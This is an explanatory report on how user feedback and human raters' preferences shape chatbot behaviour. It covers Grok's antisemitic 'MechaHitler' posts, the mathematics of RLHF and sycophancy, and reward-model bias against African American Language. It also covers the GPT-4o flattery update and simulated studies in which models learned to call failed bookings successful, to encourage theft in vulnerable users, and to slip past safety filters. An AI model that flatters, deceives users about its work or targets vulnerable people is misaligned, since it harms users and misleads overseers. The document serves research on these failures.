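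Meta published its first figures on 8 August. Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports 70,000 conversations. A quarter of participants gave feedback on 260,000 of the bot's messages, flagging 0.11 per cent as inappropriate, 1.36 per cent as nonsensical and 1 per cent as off-topic.

The figure for inappropriate messages was probably much too low. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed conversations from the first three and a half months. Users had again flagged about 0.1 per cent of the bot's messages as inappropriate, but paid reviewers who read a sample judged 1.1 per cent of the bot's messages and 10.3 per cent of the human messages inappropriate. The bot's share was 2.4 per cent in conversations the researchers classed as adversarial and 0.59 per cent in the others. The bot's weights were the same in both, so the context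 seems to have steered its replies. But part of the gap may come from how the conversations were classified, which depended on how many of their messages a safety filter had flagged.

Xu and colleagues then tried retraining a small version of the bot in different ways. A reward model rated 83.3 per cent of its replies as good before retraining. When the researchers trained it to imitate everything users had written, the figure fell to 79.0 per cent. When they trained it to imitate only the bot's own better messages and avoid the worse ones, the figure rose to 90.4 per cent. The fall to 79.0 per cent doesn't prove that the bot had learned to be abusive, since people also write differently from a chatbot in harmless ways.

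In the most hostile conversations, the small version's share of safe replies fell from 64.2 to 59.8 per cent after it learned from feedback. The share rose above 99 per cent when the researchers also taught the bot to suggest a change of subject whenever a conversation became unsafe. They added training on safe conversations to stop the bot from overusing that reply.

The best evidence that hostile users can corrupt a system comes from a constructed test that Shuster and colleagues summarise. A model that learned only from helpful users had an error rate of 4 per cent, which rose to 31 per cent with ordinary training when half of the users were trolls. Removing suspicious examples one by one reduced the rate to 19 per cent. Also considering each user's other contributions reduced it to 12 per cent, because people who give misleading feedback once tend to do it again. Unlike the Tay case,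 this test provides the evidence needed for the fourth question, because the researchers changed the mix of users and the error rate changed as a result.

### Grok and the posts on X

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". It also blamed people with Jewish surnames for extreme anti-white activism, according to *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025).

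xAI (2025) said that the cause was a software update, "independent of the underlying language model", which had left Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts" for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the details. The update had restored some old instructions to Grok. xAI ran experiments to find the harmful ones, including ablations, in which engineers remove parts of a system to see what changes. One harmful line described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and another to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI said, they made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused.

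If this is right, users' text shaped what Grok wrote without changing its weights. The effect could still build up, because each reply became part of the thread and could serve as context for the next one. Removing the old instructions would end the effect immediately, without retraining.

But users weren't the only cause in xAI's account. The company had written Grok's instructions, and its experiments tested lines in those instructions rather than users' posts. To measure how much the posts contributed, xAI would have had to keep the instructions the same and compare Grok's replies in threads with and without extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", but Engadget reports that some of its Nazi references were unprompted. The line about political correctness explains those replies better than an instruction to match the tone of a thread. MediaPost's *After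 Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated* notes that in its published instructions for Grok 4, a new version, xAI still told the model not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

The model may also have been more involved than xAI said. In its first response, which Burke quotes, the company spoke of updating the model "where training could be improved". In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), American lawmakers asked how xAI had tested an earlier update on 4 July. They also asked about an incident in May, when Grok had engaged in Holocaust denial and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change. Even if the July update left the weights alone, Grok could respond to the instructions and posts with fluent antisemitic stereotypes only because it had learned them in training.

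Grok soon called itself "MechaHitler" again, for a different reason. According to xAI's statement of 15 July, quoted by Willison (2025), Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet when users asked for one. It found a viral meme about Grok calling itself MechaHitler and used the name in its answers. xAI responded by changing Grok's instructions again.

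## How human raters' preferences shape a language model

xAI could change Grok's behaviour by rewriting its instructions, but those instructions acted on a model that had already been trained. Developers settle much of how a chatbot treats its users earlier, during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who rate its answers usually supply only a choice between two of them, and the choice doesn't record their reasons.

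### From choices to scores

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides RLHF into three stages. Developers first train the language model on examples of good answers. Raters then compare pairs of answers to the same question, and developers use the raters' choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer. Finally, developers adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first stage.

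To turn choices into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the formula gives the chance that a rater prefers the first as

1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

When two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the first is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if the first answer leads by one point and to 88 per cent if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores so that these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Conversely, if raters prefer the first answer 60 per cent of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

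This method treats each choice as a noisy reading of one stable preference. Raters' random mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes in the same direction don't, however many raters there are. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many raters' judgments in the same direction, but this is a hypothesis to test, and they have no data on it yet.

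### From scores to a changed model

Suppose a user believes the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. The model can agree or correct the mistake, and before the final stage of training it agrees 30 per cent of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, so it scores ln 1.5 higher than the correction.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the next step. Training multiplies the chance of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the chances so that they add up to 1. A larger β means that the developers put more weight on high scores and less on keeping the model close to its starting point.

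At strength 1, the agreeing answer's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45, while the correction's weight stays at 0.70. The total is 1.15, so the model now agrees 0.45 / 1.15 = 39 per cent of the time. At strength 5, the multiplier is 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and the model agrees 76 per cent of the time.

| Strength of training | Agreement if raters prefer agreeing answers 60% of the time | Agreement if raters prefer corrections 60% of the time |
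|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

Strong training turns raters' mild preference, in either direction, into a nearly fixed habit, so the model ends up far more one-sided than the raters. The advertising platform in the earlier example similarly gave nearly all its views to a text that was only slightly more popular. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time at first would still agree only 7 per cent of the time after training at strength 5.

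### When training increases sycophancy

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. Agreeing answers vary in quality, so some score higher than others. Shapira and colleagues prove that, for a given question, agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections, where r is an answer's score and β is how strongly training favours high scores. The exponential gives the highest scores much more weight than a plain average of the scores would.

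In a hypothetical example, every correction scores 1. Nine out of ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth is written so charmingly that it scores 3. Raters would choose a correction over an ordinary agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time, but over the charming one only 12 per cent of the time. Across all pairings of a correction with an agreeing answer, they would choose the correction about two-thirds of the time.

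If the model agreed 30 per cent of the time at first, training at strength 0.5 would reduce this to 26 per cent. Training at strength 2 would raise it to 71 per cent, and the model would almost always agree in the charming style. Raters who mostly prefer to see mistakes corrected can therefore produce a sycophantic model, if training is strong enough to favour the few agreeing answers they like best.

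Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added a sign that the user believed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

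They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. With more answers to choose from, agreement rose on the questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. This supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the change. The predicted size is less certain because the mathematics assumes unlimited rating data and perfect training.

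### An agreement penalty

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They prove that a penalty of the right size prevents agreement from increasing while changing the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible. In the Great Wall example, that penalty is ln 1.5, which cancels the agreeing answer's advantage, so the model still agrees 30 per cent of the time however strongly it is optimised.

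The penalty only stops training from making the problem worse, so the original 30 per cent remains. Developers would also need software to detect when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Users often imply a belief without stating it, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every question would be impractical, but a single penalty will be too large for some questions and too small for others.

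Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction in training. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy, but nobody has yet shown that their more precise correction preserves more of the benefits of RLHF.

### Do raters favour agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that human raters' preferences shape a language model's behaviour. The paper first showed that five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were sycophantic. They praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it, and often backed down when a user questioned a correct answer. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

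They then looked for the cause in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of ratings. GPT-4 described each pair of answers using 23 features, such as which was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

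In another test, Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception higher than a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45 per cent of the time. Human raters also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up. Some may have chosen a false answer because it persuaded them, or because they already believed it.

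Some kinds of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 went through reinforcement learning. But when the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers from an earlier model, two of the three kinds they measured decreased. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier training contributed.

Raters who prefer answers that agree with the user are not necessarily rewarding sycophancy, because the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to judge both how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. They examined three collections of ratings: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (votes by visitors to a public website) and Community Alignment (ratings from people in five countries).

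| Ratings | Winning answer more agreeable | Winning answer less agreeable | Wins for the more agreeable answer, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Two of these figures are close to the 60 per cent in the Great Wall example, but they include many cases where the user was right. In all three collections, raters favoured agreement when the user made a valid factual claim. When the user made an unsound moral claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost in Chatbot Arena, by 23.4 percentage points, but by only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, the less agreeable answer won more often, by 2.3 points.

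Whether raters reward flattery therefore depends on who they are and what they are asked to judge. The figure for Chatbot Arena may be high because visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the answer, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will prefer the answer that repeats it. If they are right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the public should have the same weakness. But the three collections differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't confirm the conjecture.

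Even when raters reward agreement for good reasons, a model may learn a rule that is too general. If most users in the data are right, "agree with the user" will predict the raters' choices quite well, and the model may keep following that rule when a user is wrong.

### Sycophancy without human raters

Replacing the raters with machines doesn't remove the problem. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3, a language model with openly available training data. They asked it factual questions that it answered correctly, then had a user disagree. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 per cent of the time before training on preferences and 32 per cent of the time afterwards.

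OLMo 3's developers used direct preference optimisation, a method that adjusts the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. No human raters chose between the answers. In about half of the pairs, the developers treated a large model's answer as the better one and a small model's answer as the worse one. In most of the others, GPT-4.1 chose which models' answers counted as better and worse.

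Blank and colleagues found no example in the data of a model giving in to a user who was wrong. But when they tested the two models, the large one gave in 22.5 times as often as the small one. When they trained OLMo 3 only on the pairs from these two models, OLMo 3 gave in 35 per cent of the time. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as better, the figure fell to 0.6 per cent.

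The swap gives an unusually clear answer to the fourth question, whether the behaviour goes away when the input changes. The texts were the same in both cases, so the labels made the difference. A developer could not have fixed the problem by searching the data for flattery and deleting it, because the signal was spread thinly over the whole collection. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect.

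Language models also make questionable judges, because they can favour agreeable answers more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a skew towards such answers of about 50 per cent for people, a similar skew for reward models, and one of about 75 to 85 per cent for language models acting as judges. A judge's instructions can add to this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an automated judge favour agreement. They trained a small model using judges told either to emphasise or to play down these values. Emphasising them increased inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points.

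Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger increase without any further training. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. The description was part of the context, like the posts that Grok answered, so removing it would remove its effect.

### How reward models treat African American Language

Raters' choices could also teach a model to treat groups of people differently. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested this with African American Language, a variety of English that many Black people in the United States and Canada speak. It has its own grammar. For example, speakers can leave out "is" in some sentences.

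Researchers took 1,843 pairs of answers from a standard test for reward models, in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. They used software to translate the questions and answers from mainstream English into African American Language, then checked whether 17 reward models still gave the better answer a higher score. All 17 did worse on the translated text, by an average of 4 percentage points, and for 12 of them the drop was too large to attribute to chance.

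Some of the errors affected safety. One reward model correctly favoured a refusal to help as the answer to "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the same question was written without the word "is".

The reward models also generally gave lower scores to the translated answers. Even when the question was in African American Language, they gave higher scores to replies in mainstream English. A chatbot trained with these scores would learn to avoid the dialect, even with people who use it.

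The evidence is weaker for text written by people. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 tweets and other texts in African American Language, and human translations of them into mainstream English. Six reward models gave significantly higher scores to the mainstream versions, nine gave higher scores to the originals and two showed no clear difference. These texts were not answers to questions, so they were an unusual test for a reward model. The machine translations were also an imperfect test. Speakers of the dialect had rated the translation method only 3 out of 5 for naturalness in an earlier check, so the reward models may have given lower scores for awkward writing as well as for the dialect.

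Nobody has shown that the raters behind these models disliked African American Language. Mire and colleagues suggest a partial explanation that doesn't require prejudice. The rating data contain very little of the dialect, and a reward model trained on few examples of a dialect will be worse at scoring answers written in it. It is also unclear whether chatbots should reply in the dialect. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

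### Prejudice that remains under the surface

Human feedback can make a model's open statements about a group much kinder while leaving its other judgments almost unchanged. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted a method that linguists use to study people's attitudes. Without mentioning race, they gave language models a tweet in African American Language and a version of it in standard English, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy", and measured which adjectives the models associated with each writer.

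The adjectives that three of the older models linked most strongly with the dialect included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which American students had also chosen to describe Black people in studies from 1933 and 1951. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave more positive descriptions. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and texts containing errors, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

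The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. They matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of those who used the dialect and 22.8 per cent of those who used standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures measure prejudice in the models and don't predict real sentences.

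To study the effect of human feedback, Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. They rated each model's choice of adjectives on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated openly | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Race implied only by dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes became much more favourable, while the change in the hidden ones was too small to distinguish from chance, so the gap between the two widened. Hofmann and colleagues think that developers knew to look for open racism but not for prejudice against a dialect, and that the rating data therefore contained no examples to teach the models to treat the two kinds of English equally.

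This may help explain why the hiring audits found that many recent models favour candidates with typically Black names. A name is a fairly obvious sign of race, and developers have worked to correct for such signs. The same models could still mark down a cover letter written in African American Language, and an audit that changed only the names would not detect this bias.

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in more than human feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) ran a better-controlled test. They measured the associations of Llama 3, an open-weight model, before and after training it on human preferences. They tried three training methods, longer training and other collections of ratings. The hidden associations barely changed, while the open ones changed more easily.

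Their results support Hofmann and colleagues' finding that the associations persist, but the associations themselves were different. Llama 3 linked both very positive and very negative traits with African American Language, and neutral traits with standard English. When race was stated openly, its associations with African Americans were negative, unlike those in the earlier study. Meta's own fully trained version of Llama 3 showed less of the original pattern but linked nearly all traits, good and bad, more strongly with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues only had the resources to train small models and adjust them lightly, so more intensive training might have had a larger effect.

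In their experiment, the hidden associations came from earlier training on text, before any ratings were used. Training on the ratings mostly failed to remove them, and the dialect's absence from the data was only part of the reason. When Barnhart and colleagues trained on rating data translated into African American Language, the associations shifted somewhat towards the dialect, but the overall pattern remained.

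*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) later extended the method by having models judge the writers of matching tweets both separately and together. The models showed more dialect bias when they judged the writers together. This could matter for RLHF, because language models that stand in for human raters often compare answers side by side.

### A bias that comes with better answers

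A model can even acquire a bias that its raters dislike. Suppose every well-written answer in the rating data recommends a certain brand of shoes, and no badly written answer does. Raters choose the well-written answers. A reward model that scores answers on their writing will predict these choices perfectly, but so will one that scores them on whether they recommend the brand, and nothing in the data shows which feature the raters preferred.

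In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a language model whose better answers tended to include an irrelevant word, while its worse answers did not. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, then ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. Only the winning answer contained the word in 41 per cent of the resulting pairs, and only the losing answer did in 0.1 per cent. A survey of human raters gave similar figures of 36 and 1 per cent.

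Training on the preferences raised the share of the model's answers that contained the word from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Yet when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79 per cent of the time, but the reward model trained on its rankings preferred the one with the word 77 per cent of the time.

The bias did not grow when Hahm and colleagues built a version whose answers were equally good with and without the word, but it did grow when the answers containing the word were even slightly better. In that case, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers tripled the share with the word, from 11 to 33 per cent. In further experiments they replaced the word with more serious biases, including sexism and the promotion of particular brands, and these grew as well.

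Hahm and colleagues created the link on purpose, and say it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training. It is plausible, because good answers and unwanted habits can easily have a common source. In Blank and colleagues' experiment, the more capable model was also the more sycophantic one, so the better answers came with a habit that nobody had chosen. Hahm and colleagues also cite research in which reward models trained to prefer true statements showed a political bias.

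The reward model can also add its own bias. Developers usually build it from an existing language model, which has already learned much from text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, Google's family of open models, favoured different values even after training on identical ratings. The raters' choices therefore can't explain the difference.

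Biased output after RLHF does not prove that the raters were biased. Developers can test the raters directly by showing them answers that differ only in the suspected bias, as Hahm and colleagues did with GPT-4.1. If the raters have no preference, or prefer the unbiased answer, recruiting different raters is unlikely to help. It would be better to add comparisons in which the biased and unbiased answers are otherwise equally good, so that the reward model can learn that the raters were not choosing answers for their bias.

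## Training on the reactions of everyday users

Developers usually pay raters to compare answers to questions the raters didn't ask. They can also learn from how users react to a finished chatbot, such as by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, rephrasing a question, saying thanks or leaving. These reactions cost the developer almost nothing and arrive quickly, in huge numbers. Because users wanted the answer for some purpose, their reactions can expose faults that a paid rater would miss, such as code that doesn't run on the user's computer.

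Having a stake in the answer can also distort a user's judgment. Someone who has just described a quarrel with their sister may prefer advice that takes their side. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found some evidence of this when they grouped ratings by how much was at stake in the user's claim. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, the preference for the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 percentage points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes. Among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves, the preference fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. The two groups also saw different questions and answers, so the contrast is only suggestive.

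Users also rate responses without knowing about failures the assistant has hidden from them. Suppose an assistant fails to complete 10 out of 100 hotel bookings. If it admits the failures, 2 of the 10 customers press thumbs-up. If it tells them that their rooms are booked, 8 do. Training on these reactions rewards the lie, because the customers rate the chat weeks before they arrive at the hotel and discover they have no room.

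### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. On Sunday night it tried to correct this behaviour by changing ChatGPT's system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

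OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which score answers for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that its changes together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

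A new signal can do this without making the main one less accurate. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. The frank answer leads by 0.59 to 0.45 if thumbs count for a tenth of the total, but the flattering answer leads by 0.65 to 0.55 if they count for half. The order flips once thumbs count for more than a third. Strong training can then make the model flatter habitually even if the flattering answer scores only slightly higher, as in the Great Wall example.

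OpenAI's "early assessment" was that several changes may have caused the problem in combination, though each had looked beneficial by itself. Besides adding the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The rollback reversed all these changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. To find out how much the ratings mattered, OpenAI would have to retrain the update without them and compare the two versions, but it reported no such experiment in either statement. Sunday's new instructions don't identify the cause either, because they reduced the harm without changing the model's weights.

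Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It decided to trust the users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a poor safeguard because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which answers users preferred, and how much they used the model. If flattery earns thumbs-up ratings, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on a test that counts them. The testers' unease provided less evidence, but it was independent of the signal OpenAI had just added to the training.

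OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to offer some users an early trial version. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it did promise to base its use of feedback more on long-term satisfaction.

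### Did users teach the model to flatter?

Evidence from another company supports OpenAI's suspicion about thumbs ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, including conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that users would end up with distorted beliefs or make choices that didn't reflect their own values. Conversations where this risk was moderate or severe received a higher proportion of thumbs-up than conversations in general. The ratings came from real users, although people who rate conversations may not be typical. The finding shows what these users approved of, but a model would learn from their approval only if somebody trained it on the ratings.

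But a model may be sycophantic before it receives any feedback of this kind. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. After learning from examples of good answers, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they would show after training on preferences. That later training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

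This seems to conflict with the experiment by Blank and colleagues, in which preference training made OLMo 3 give in to mistaken users far more often. Yang and colleagues also tested a version of OLMo 3, but by their measure it gave in only slightly more often, with the rate rising from 60.5 to 63.8 per cent. Their test was harsher, with up to four increasingly forceful objections to each answer, so the model was already giving in most of the time and had less room to get worse.

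None of the three models was trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a mass audience, so the study can't rule out that the ratings OpenAI added made GPT-4o more flattering. The study does make it likely that GPT-4o already tended to flatter before the update. This fits OpenAI's statement that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

### Four simulated settings

Training on users' reactions can also produce behaviour worse than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small version of Llama 3 that Meta had already trained to be safe. They had it talk to other language models, which played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. They treated the highest-scoring sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-scoring sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained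 the model on these two groups, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

They chose four settings in which they expected users' ratings to reward bad behaviour.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the wish, sometimes with practical advice |
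| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To claim success, ignore the error or discourage the trip |
| Advice | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks, so that users were more likely to try it |
| Politics | Agreement with the user's views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In most cases the original model had behaved well, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicines from work to sell, and the trained model called the plan clever.

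Tay repeated insults that its users had dictated, but no simulated user in this experiment showed the model how to lie about a booking. The users only rated the model's replies. Those replies varied, some of them were slightly evasive, and training made the better-rated ones more common.

### The exploitable 2 per cent

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in the therapy setting into two groups. Exploitable users, whose profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings to harmful encouragement. The other users, whose profiles described them as independent, preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while behaving well with everyone else.

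Suppose exploitable users rate encouragement 9 out of 10 and sound advice 4, while other users rate encouragement 3 and sound advice 8. A model would get the highest ratings by encouraging the exploitable users and giving the others sound advice.

| What the model does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 7.92 |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 |
| Encourages only the exploitable 2 per cent | 8.02 |

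Encouraging every user would sharply lower ratings, so a model that could not tell users apart would learn to give sound advice. Once it can tell them apart, it scores highest by encouraging only the users who would rate that highly. A company tracking average satisfaction would see it rise by a tenth of a point, which looks like a small improvement.

The profiles made the exploitable users easy to spot, but the model could also learn to target them from less obvious clues. In a follow-up where half of the users were exploitable, the researchers made favourite colour the only difference between the profiles, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another version, both groups opened the conversation identically and differed only in what they wrote next. The model behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with exploitable users and, by mistake, in 20 per cent of conversations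 with the others.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on raters on average, but it can't adapt them to one rater's weaknesses. A chatbot that stores details about its users has the information it would need to adapt its tricks to each of them.

### Safety data and filters

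Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into each round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safe examples made up to three quarters of the data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Those tests were already unreliable in this setting. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original because the tests did not contain the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

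They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming success after a failure, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed many of these replies, even though the researchers had shown it the failed bookings and told it that users could not see them. In the therapy setting, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to cause harm from the borderline ones that got through.

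### How much simulated users can show

No real people took part in these experiments, which is an obvious objection to them. Williams and colleagues admit that some details are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails, but say they wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible situations, not measure how common it is. For that purpose, it is enough if a small minority of real users would reward harmful answers. Repeatedly retraining a chatbot on the reactions of real people in distress would also be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite a separate study in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

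The reply makes a convincing case that such a minority exists. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025, along with their comments. Many users found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, and some tested for it by proposing bad ideas on purpose. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming answers, and some users described their reliance on these answers as an addiction. Some people may also deliberately reward harmful answers in order to corrupt a model.

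The reply is weaker on whether a real system could learn from so few people. The simulated users consistently rated every response, whereas real users rarely rate responses and do so for all sorts of reasons. A pattern among 2 per cent of them might be too faint for training to pick up. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that this kind of training can single out vulnerable people, but they can't show how often it does.

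### Thanks for a failed task

A model can learn from misleading reactions even when no user is vulnerable and the model has no strategy for pleasing people. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models work as customer-service agents for simulated airline and shop customers. Each night the models trained on the day's conversations that a separate model had judged successful, based on how the customer reacted at the end.

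The customers could not see the company's database, so they didn't know whether the agent had changed their booking correctly. They often thanked it sincerely after it had failed. The separate model correctly identified their thanks, but 80 per cent of the conversations it chose for training were failures. After 30 days, the larger of the two agents completed 2 per cent of its airline tasks, down from 25 per cent. Copies trained on conversations in which the task had actually succeeded ended at 35 per cent. Each group had only three copies. Even the copies trained on true successes got worse at some other tasks, so not all of the damage came from the customers' thanks.

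In an online shop where simulated customers could see what the agent had bought, their reactions were a better training signal. Kongsilp used a reader that ignored polite thanks and waited for a clear verdict on the purchase. After two weeks, four of the five agents trained this way performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true outcomes. The fifth agent's performance collapsed after it learned from a single customer who had politely given up. By day 60, the other four had also lost most of their gains, although nearly all of their lessons were correct. Kongsilp could not explain this decline.

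### Learning from what users write next

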